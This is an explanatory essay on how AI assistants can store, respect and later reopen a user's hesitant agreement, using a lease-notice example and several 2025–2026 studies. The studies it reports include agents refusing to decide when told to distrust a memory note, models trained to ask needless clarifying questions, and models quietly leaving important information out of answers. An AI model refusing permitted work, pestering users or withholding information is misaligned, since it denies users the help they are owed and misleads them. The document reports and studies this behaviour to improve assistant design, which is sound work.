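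The reader may still overlook those words. When Kwon's agents read the casual remark about Alice's promotion from the verbatim store, only Claude Sonnet 4.6 treated it as doubtful. Stating the uncertainty as well therefore helps.

In a second paper, Kwon (2026), in *Explicit, Not Longer*, compared two ways of doing so. One put the doubt in brackets after the claim, and the other gave it a labelled field, such as "CERTAINTY: rumor". Two Claude models then had to squeeze eight notes into 25 words, or even 12. Across 60 claims, the doubt survived in this share of cases:

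| Model | In brackets | In a labelled field |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 14.4% | 30.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 40.8% | 56.1% |

Kwon published the prediction, then repeated the test on Haiku with 60 new claims and found a gain of 15.6 points. Padding the bracketed version with extra words didn't help. Stating the doubt in full sentences worked about as well as the labels. With higher word limits, the labels made little difference.

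Even with labels, Haiku lost the doubt in about 70 percent of cases under these limits. A developer should therefore exempt a pending decision about someone's home from compression. A single certainty field also works badly when sources disagree. If the user says yes on the 10th and the user's partner says no on the 12th, the assistant should store both replies with their dates.

Telling the model to preserve doubt is easier but less dependable. In Kwon's tests with Alice, wrongly granted requests fell from 45 to 10 percent when the model was told to keep hedges. Panthi and colleagues found that asking models to preserve tense and aspect eliminated the loss in two models but made it worse in two others.

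Software can also check each note before saving it. *FACTWASH* (2026) describes a check that compares a note with its source and flags missing attributions and increased certainty. It argues for checking at this stage because a stored memory outlasts the conversation that could have corrected it. But in *Memory Is a Derivation* (2026), a checker built on a Qwen model let through between 77 and 85 percent of 78 notes that the conversation didn't support, depending on how much it could read and how it checked them.

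### A record for the lease

A record of the agreement on the 10th could look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Proposal | Give the landlord notice on the 30th |
| Proposed by | The assistant, on the 10th |
| Exact replies | "I guess so, yeah." Then: "ok, as long as the new place is signed by then." |
| Certainty | Hesitant, reason unknown |
| Conditions | New lease signed by the 30th (unsigned on the 10th) |
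| Allowed now | Draft and schedule the notice, book cancellable movers |
| Last reversible date | The 30th, until the notice goes out |
| Triggers | New flat delayed, large new cost, lease still unsigned on the 27th, notice due in three days, user raises it |

The record lists the reason for the hesitation as unknown because the assistant could only guess at it. *DyadMem* (2026), a benchmark of long-term memory, includes rules that admit most kinds of memory only if someone stated or explicitly confirmed them. These rules would exclude "User is reluctant to leave". They also exclude one-off emotions, so software that followed them strictly might discard the hesitation too. Attaching the hesitation to the decision gives the software a reason to keep it.

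If the assistant never asked about conditions, the record should say "not asked" instead of "none", because models can misread an empty field. The memory system Graphiti has a field for the date when a fact stops being true. Panthi and colleagues found that displaying this field as "valid until: not set" when it was empty made models more confident that a temporary fact still held.

The record can change as the user says more. *MRMS* (2026) proposes a memory system that first records a statement only as something a person said, and turns it into a lasting commitment only when there is stronger evidence. In the lease example, "I guess so, yeah" would be stored only as a reply until the user typed "send" on the 27th. The assistant would then add that message, with its date, and mark the decision as confirmed. A simple program could block the notice until the record contained such a confirmation,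 without a model judging anyone's tone.

### When a stored doubt prompts needless questions

An assistant that reads "hesitant" in every session may keep asking about the move. Kwon's agents made a similar mistake when Alice really did have the access recorded in the note. Adding that nobody had verified the note made them refuse to decide in 0 to 74 percent of cases, depending on the model. An instruction not to trust the note made all five models refuse every time. The agents passed the decision to someone else, who in the lease example would be the user. If the assistant had a one-in-five chance of asking in each of ten later sessions, the user could expect two needless questions.

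The "Allowed now" and "Triggers" fields are meant to prevent this by recording what the assistant can do despite the doubt and when to revisit it. The software could also leave the certainty field out of sessions about boxes and vans, and show it only when a trigger occurs or the assistant is about to do something irreversible. If a user has asked for fewer questions, the software should store that request too. *Why Bother Me Again?* (2026) tests this kind of memory.

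Li, Yao and Zheng (2026), in *Remember, Verify, or Ask?*, tested whether models can identify when they should ask the user about a remembered remark. The models could save the remark, use it once, check an outside source or ask the user. Asking was correct for 12 of the 70 test items. Qwen3.5-9B identified none of the 12 when given only definitions of the options, while Claude Haiku 4.5 identified nine when also given a set of rules. In close cases, the benchmark favours asking over saving, because a wrong note can affect later sessions while an unnecessary question is at least visible. Li and colleagues assume that a wrong note is worse, but they don't measure this. The career agent's repeated demands were also visible, yet they may have left people more doubtful.

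### Who can see the doubt

The landlord will learn from the notice that the user is leaving, but doesn't need to know that the user hesitated. A flatmate or ex-partner with access to the account might care more about the hesitation than the moving date. Over time, a store of exact replies could also show when a person tends to give in, such as late at night or after a dozen questions, and a removal company could use that pattern to time its sales offers.

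*AIM* (2026) describes a memory system for assistants with several users that sorts memories into private and public. If two flatmates shared the assistant helping with the move, it could make the moving date public and keep one flatmate's "I guess so, yeah" private. The assistant should also leave the hesitation out of anything it drafts for other people.

An assistant can also record a doubt about one decision as a trait of the user. In *Remembered as Brief* (Cahyono, 2026), simulated users mentioned during an unrelated chat that they got anxious and were hopeless with numbers and forms. This appeared in the notes in 78 to 100 percent of cases, depending on the model, in one case as "gets anxious easily". With the note, four of the five models left important information out of later answers on other subjects 5 to 14 percentage points more often than without it, usually without telling the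 user. Some of the increase came from having had an earlier chat at all, and only one model showed a clear increase compared with the same chat without the remark. Still, an assistant that recorded "I guess so" as "User is indecisive" might start leaving out information to make decisions easier for the user.

To limit these risks, the assistant can store the user's doubt only with the lease decision, let the user read and correct the record, and delete the exact replies once the notice has gone out and the assistant no longer needs them. But if the assistant sent the notice because the user said "I guess so, yeah", those words are the user's best evidence that they never clearly agreed, and the developer might prefer to have them deleted. The assistant should therefore offer the user a copy before deleting anything.

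## Training and testing when to reopen a decision

Even with a complete record of what the user said, an assistant must judge when to bring up the notice again. Developers can train that judgement, but the usual training methods and many tests evaluate one reply at a time.

### What a rating of one reply leaves out

Many developers train assistants on people's preferences. Raters compare two replies to the same message, and training makes the model more likely to write the kind they prefer. Suppose the message is "I guess so, yeah". One reply confirms that the notice is scheduled for the 30th, and the other asks whether the date depends on anything. The rater may well prefer the first, because it completes the task and nothing in the comparison shows that the new landlord hasn't signed. In the earlier illustrative numbers, asking about the notice had a benefit of 100 units and a drawback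 of one, but a rater who reads only the reply will notice only the drawback.

Raters can also make the opposite mistake. "Are you still happy with the move?" may seem considerate to a rater who doesn't know that the assistant already asked it on Monday and Tuesday.

Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, instead reward a reply for how the rest of the conversation goes:

1. The model writes a possible reply.
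2. Another language model plays the user, who has a goal that the assistant can't see, and the two continue the conversation for a few turns.
3. A scoring program rates the whole conversation for success at the task and for how engaging it was, and subtracts a penalty for length.
4. The average score over such continuations becomes the reward for the original reply.

In one example, a user asks for a program that splits a text file into words. The untrained model assumes the user wants lowercase text with common words removed, and writes the code without asking. The trained model first asks about the user's preferred text-splitting tool, error handling and installing the required software. A judge that scored only the reply's helpfulness rated the immediate code higher, but the conversation-level reward was higher for the questions because they led to a working program.

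In a study with 201 people who wrote documents with an assistant, the trained model raised satisfaction by 17.6 percent and cut the time spent by 10.4 percent. But a separate test, on questions that were sometimes ambiguous, showed that it had also learned to ask when it didn't need to:

| Model | Asked about ambiguous questions | Asked about clear questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 15% | 4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, before training | 16% | 10% |
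| Llama-3.1-8B, after training | 53% | 28% |

This method would need changes before it could teach an assistant when to reopen the lease decision. The simulated continuations ran for three turns at most, and the 27th is several sessions away. A developer would have to simulate those sessions too, including the assistant's notes between them, and penalize the assistant each time it reopened a decision without good reason. The simulated users also had a definite goal for the assistant to uncover. A user with mixed feelings about moving may have no hidden answer, and an assistant rewarded for finding one might push the user towards it.

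### How often models ask

Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding*, studied how people and assistants make sure they understand each other, which linguists call grounding. They used a language model to label the turns in two datasets of AI chats and a third in which a person played the assistant. In the AI chats, users asked for clarification in 6 percent of their turns and the models in 2 percent. Users also asked follow-up questions about 16 times as often as the models.

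The threefold gap in clarification is weaker evidence than it sounds because it compares users with assistants, and people who played the assistant also asked for clarification in only 2 percent of their turns. This difference in roles explains less of the gap in follow-up questions, since users asked only 1.7 times as many as the human assistants. Users also corrected a misunderstanding in 18 percent of their turns with AI, compared with 3 percent when a person played the assistant. These comparisons are rough because the datasets cover different tasks.

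HumanAgencyBench, a benchmark by Sturgeon and colleagues, includes 500 requests that lack crucial information. Across 20 models, the average score for asking for the missing information was 12.8 percent, and 12 models scored below 10 percent. The best, an October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 66.9 percent, but its score fell after almost any addition to the request, such as a word limit. The models averaged 38.7 percent on leaving important decisions to the user. They typically expressed some reluctance to decide, then recommended an option anyway.

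Newer models may do better. More importantly for the lease example, each test is a single message, so it contains no accepted decision to reopen. All 500 incomplete requests also call for a question, so an assistant could score well by asking a specific question every time. Shaikh and colleagues' benchmark of about 1,800 tasks is a better model for a test of reopening because it requires an assistant to choose when to ask.

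### Acting on the latest decision

Reopening a decision helps only if the assistant then acts on the user's answer. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* using Intent-Eval, a benchmark of 414 tasks in tool use, programming, databases and mathematics. In one task, the model must calculate the cost of a chef's four 50-pound bags of onions at $1.50 a pound. Partway through, the user suggests that the chef bought two bags. The correct answer is $150 if the user then says "Let it change as proposed", but still $300 if the user says "Ignore that revision".

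Eight models had these average scores:

| How the user presented the task | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| All in one message | 91.7% |
| Over several messages | 55.4% |
| Over several messages, with two extra questions about a detail | 51.0% |
| Over several messages, with a change that the user accepted | 49.9% |
| Over several messages, with a change that the user rejected | 47.4% |

Accuracy was 5.55 points lower after an accepted change than in the uninterrupted conversation, and 8.06 points lower after a rejected one. Extra talk could account for much of this, because two harmless questions that didn't change the task lowered accuracy by 4.43 points. But the models also seemed to treat what the user had only mentioned as decided. When a model solved the uninterrupted version but failed after a rejection, its answer contained the rejected proposal about 60 percent of the time.

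Repetition made this worse. After four rejected proposals about the same detail, accuracy in four models was 20.8 points lower than in the uninterrupted version, compared with 8.1 points lower after four rounds of harmless questions. In these tasks the user proposed the changes, but an assistant that keeps reopening a decision might have the same problem. If it asks whether the user would prefer the 15th, then the end of next month, and the user says no to both, it has put two wrong dates into the conversation, and either could end up in the notice.

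### Training on what is still in force

Chen and colleagues used the models' much better performance on single messages to train them for longer conversations:

1. They write each task as two complete messages, one with the original requirement and one with the change, and keep it only if the model can solve both.
2. They make two copies of the model, a "teacher" that stays fixed and a "student" that they train.
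3. The student has the whole conversation with a simulated user, including the proposed change and the user's decision about it.
4. The teacher receives only the single message that matches the decision. After an acceptance, that is the changed task, and otherwise it is the original.
5. The student writes its final answer. At every step of that answer, both copies assign a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word).
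6. Training adjusts the student to bring its probabilities closer to the teacher's. After training, the student works without the teacher.

In symbols, the training reduces:

**loss = average over the answer's tokens of JS(student's probabilities, teacher's probabilities)**

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are and is zero when they match. The final loss averages this over four versions of each conversation: one uninterrupted, one with harmless questions, one with an accepted change and one with a rejected change.

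Across four models, the method raised average accuracy from 40.3 to 51.1 percent. This was 3.73 points higher than with ordinary training on the teacher's correct answers. After rejected changes, however, the method did no better than ordinary training, and accuracy was still only 38.6 percent.

Every acceptance in the benchmark is clear, so nobody knows how the models or the training would handle "I guess so". The method also requires the developer to know which requirement is in force when writing the teacher's message, and a hesitant yes leaves that unclear. The teacher's message could instead describe the agreement as provisional: "The notice is scheduled for the 30th. The user agreed hesitantly, on condition that the new lease is signed. Get a clear reply before sending." The student would then learn to work out this status from the conversation. But someone would first have to judge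 that this was the right status, whereas anyone can check a fact such as the price of the onions.

### Learning how much checking a user wants

Users differ in whether they want an assistant to ask before every booking. *Why Bother Me Again?* introduces MemPABench, which tests whether an assistant can learn such preferences over time. Its four simulated users, based on disguised television characters, each go through 99 sessions covering four months. Each user has 14 interaction preferences, with separate settings for work and personal life, and reveals them only by reacting to what the assistant does. Each user also changes five settings after something the assistant did had an unwelcome result.

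One preference sets how much the assistant does without asking. On the strictest setting, it asks before it drafts anything, changes a record or messages an outsider. On the middle setting, it drafts and makes routine changes alone but asks before making important changes or sending anything to an outsider. On the loosest, it acts and reports afterwards. The middle setting would suit the lease well.

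The researchers compared four memory systems, each with four models:

| What the assistant had | Chose the right setting | Right before and after a change | Right at work and at home when the two differed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 49.6% | 11.2% | 21.8% |
| One of three systems that search past sessions | about 50% | 11–15% | 20–22% |
| A file of notes that it read in full | 59.2% | 25.4% | 14.4% |
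| The correct setting, given directly | about 99% | 98.3% | 99.5% |

Random choice would have scored 45.2 percent in the first column, so most of the memory systems were nearly useless for this purpose. The search systems looked for earlier material related to the user's latest message, which usually meant past tasks on the same subject. In a sample of decisions, they supplied a relevant preference in 7 of 334 cases, while the file did so in 60 of 111. In two cases the researchers traced in detail, every system had stored the user's preference, but the search failed to find it. Similarly, when a user asks about movers, a search might return old van quotes and miss the user's earlier request, "please stop checking everything with me".

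With the file, the assistant often applied work preferences at home or home preferences at work, which is why using the file scored lower than using no memory in the last column. The models' default behavior also made five settings especially hard to follow, including short replies and asking for missing details one at a time. Even when the models had the correct setting and chose it, they followed these five well in only 60 percent of cases, compared with 95 percent for the rest.

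A developer could therefore keep a user's preferences about being asked questions in a short list that the assistant always reads, and note where each one applies, so that a request for "fewer questions about vans" doesn't also reduce questions about the lease. Even a perfect list wouldn't settle what "I guess so" means, though. The assistant could learn from it that a user wants to approve outgoing letters, but not whether they have approved this one.

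### Rewriting "respect hesitation"

The audit in *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* suggests that just adding "respect the user's hesitation" to the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation, would do little. The career agent, whose repeated demands may have left people more doubtful, followed some rules that could be checked by counting. It kept 72 percent of its replies within a two-sentence limit and used the scripted ending in 98 percent of sessions.

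The agent was much worse at following rules about manner. Despite an instruction not to be overly agreeable, it praised or reassured people in 51.7 percent of its turns. With an instruction to ask gently challenging questions, it challenged people in 1.2 percent of its turns, compared with 1.1 percent under an earlier prompt that never mentioned challenge.

The agent also broke a rule that anyone with the transcripts could check by counting. The earlier prompt allowed only one question at a time, but the agent asked for several answers at once in 39 percent of its turns. The agent ran on GPT-4o, so newer models may follow both kinds of rule better, but a developer would have to run the same audit to find out.

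The audit recommends replacing "do not be overly agreeable" with a limit of one affirming clause per reply. "Respect hesitation" could become:

| Rule | How to check it |
|---|---|
| Store a hedged acceptance in the user's exact words | Compare the record with the transcript |
| Ask for each decision once, unless a listed trigger has occurred since | Count the decision demands and match each repeat to a trigger |
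| Name the new fact or approaching deadline when reopening a decision | Look for it in the message |
| Don't praise an option while asking about it | Read the messages that contain decision demands |
| Don't question a step that the user can undo for free just because of a hedge | List the questions about such steps and look for another reason |
| Take no irreversible step without a clear reply to a question that names the step and its date | Have software block the step until the record contains that reply |

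Software can enforce the last rule if the developer has listed the irreversible steps. For most of the others, a person or another model has to read the transcript to check compliance. An assistant might also learn to follow a rule's wording while defeating its purpose. For example, a user who reads "Just let me know if you'd rather stay put!" every day will feel asked to decide, even though the sentence isn't a question. Reviewers should count such invitations as decision demands.

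### A test with matched cases

None of these benchmarks tests whether an assistant reopens the right decisions after a hesitant yes. A test could do this with pairs of cases that differ in one respect, so that a change in the assistant's behaviour has only one likely cause:

| What differs | Case A | Case B | Suggested response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedge | "Yes" to a non-refundable deposit | "I guess so" to the same deposit | Pay in A, check in B |
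| Stakes | "I guess so" to a photo label | "I guess so" to the lease notice | Act in A, check in B |
| Reversibility | "I guess so" to movers who allow free cancellation | "I guess so" to movers who keep the full fee | Book in A, check in B |
| Author of the proposal | The user asks the assistant to pay the deposit, "I guess" | The assistant suggests paying and the user says "I guess so" | Pay in A, check in B |
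| New information | A second removal firm is free that day | The new flat will be two weeks late | Say nothing in A, raise it in B |

Each of the five features has two values, so one scenario produces 2⁵ = 32 versions, and ten scenarios produce 320. Testing every combination matters because the features interact. Under the earlier formula, a hedge should change what the assistant does about the deposit, but not about the photo label or the notice. An assistant that reacts to "I guess" in every case would pass the deposit pair and fail the other two.

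The test should run each case three times, giving the assistant first the whole conversation, then only its stored notes, and finally a correct list of the relevant facts. The developer needs to fix the memory if the assistant fails only with the notes, and the model's judgement if it fails even with the list.

A reply should earn full marks only if it reopens the decision well, for example by mentioning the delay with the new flat instead of asking whether the user is sure.

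### Comparing three policies

Suppose a developer picks 50 cases that warrant reopening and 50 that don't. One assistant always reopens the decision, one never does, and a selective one gets 80 percent of each group right. The total cost is the number of needless questions plus the number of missed cases times a ratio r, which is how many needless questions would be as bad as one miss. These are the results for ratios of 1 and 10:

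| Policy | Missed | Needless | Cost if r = 1 | Cost if r = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 0 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Never | 50 | 0 | 50 | 500 |
| Selective | 10 | 10 | 20 | 110 |

The selective assistant has the best accuracy, but once a miss is more than four times as bad as a needless question, always reopening has the lower cost. That would be a poor reason to build an assistant that always asks, because half the cases in the test warrant reopening and far fewer probably would in a real move. If only 50 decisions in 1,000 do, the same three policies produce:

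| Policy | Missed | Needless | Cost if r = 1 | Cost if r = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 0 | 950 | 950 | 950 |
| Never | 50 | 0 | 50 | 500 |
| Selective | 10 | 190 | 200 | 290 |

Now the selective policy is best when r is between 4.75 and 76. Below that range the assistant should never reopen the decision, and above it the assistant should always check. A photo label falls below the range and the notice far above it, so the selective policy is useful for decisions in between, such as the deposit.

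A single score for all these decisions would hide this, so the developer should report misses and needless questions separately for each level of stakes. The same arithmetic also gives a reason for caution about training models to ask more. By Wu and colleagues' figures, the trained Llama asked about more than three times as many ambiguous questions as GPT-4o did. But if only 5 percent of questions were ambiguous and a miss were ten times as bad as a needless question, the trained model would do slightly worse overall, with a weighted error total of 499 per 1,000 questions, against 465 for GPT-4o.

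These totals also treat every needless question as equally bad. The twentieth is probably worse than the first, because of approval fatigue.

### Can a model play a hesitant user?

Testing thousands of conversations with real people is slow and expensive, so developers often have a language model play the user. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) tested how well this works for training. They trained copies of the same small assistant against different simulated users, then had 283 people compare the results. Training against a model only told to act like a user made no detectable difference, and people preferred the trained assistant to the original 51 percent of the time. That rate rose to 58 percent when the assistant was trained against a model fitted to real users' messages.

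Models that role-play users tend to be too cooperative and to write neat, complete messages. Using a larger model helped when it was fitted to real messages, but not when it was role-playing. Real users still liked the assistant that Wu and colleagues developed using a role-playing model, so the method can work for some tasks. But a simulator that is too agreeable is a particularly poor choice for simulating hesitation.

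*A Thousand Faces* found a similar problem in tests of persuasion. One method persuaded 37 percent of the paper's simulated people, who had detailed personal histories and reasons for their views, compared with 89 to 100 percent on three older benchmarks. The more realistic people may explain only part of the gap, because the benchmarks define success differently and the paper's own benchmark requires explicit acceptance with no unmet condition.

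For the lease, a developer could give each simulated user a private reason for hesitating, such as politeness, a missing signature or a habit of saying "I guess". The simulated user would act on that reason without stating it, and the scorer could check whether the assistant responded sensibly. Messages from real users would make the wording more natural, but those that Suh and colleagues used came from chats with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023 and 2024, which probably include few people letting an assistant end a lease.

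### Who should label the cases

One of the two judgements in labelling is how hesitant the words sound, and people can agree on this quite well. In the audit of the career agent, two coders used a five-point scale to rate how certain each person sounded, and 99 percent of their ratings were within a point of each other.

People disagree much more about whether the assistant should reopen the decision. HumanAgencyBench collected comparable human judgements of whether a reply supported the user's agency. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, the agreement between individual raters and the average of the others was only 0.32. OpenAI's o3 model scored 0.58 for agreement with the average human score, which makes it a useful stand-in for a panel of raters but doesn't show that the panel was right.

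Someone who thinks a yes is final will also label the cases differently from someone who thinks a hesitant yes isn't consent. Labellers could avoid this dispute by recording whether the user stated a condition, whether anything relevant has changed, and whether the user can undo the next step. The developer would then publish its rule for deciding the correct answer from those facts, and people who disagreed could score the same cases with their own rule. Several people should label each case, including some who don't work for the developer, and the test results should separate out the cases on which they disagree.

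A developer could ask volunteers to go through their own past conversations and explain what they meant by hesitant agreements such as "I guess so". The volunteers would know things about those replies that no outside labeller could, though their memories would be imperfect, and knowing how things turned out might bias them.

### Following up with real users

Cases and simulations can show whether an assistant follows a policy, but not whether the policy is good for people. Researchers could test that by randomly varying what an assistant does after a user hesitantly agrees to something they can undo, such as booking movers who allow free cancellation. Some users would get no question, some would get one clarifying question, and some would hear about the booking again only if a trigger occurred. The researchers should do the same with users who agree without hesitation, to learn whether the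 hesitation makes any difference.

The researchers couldn't ethically let unconfirmed lease notices go out to see what happened. For irreversible steps, every user should get a question, and they could vary its timing and wording instead.

The study would need about 435 people in each of its two groups to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall in unwanted bookings from 10 to 5 percent, at the usual 5 percent significance level. The researchers should ask users again after the move about regret, doubt and how often the assistant bothered them, because users may be pleased with an assistant that acts without asking again and regret the result a month later. They should pay people for answering whatever happened, because someone who lost a flat over a misread "I guess so" might otherwise not want further contact with the assistant's developer.
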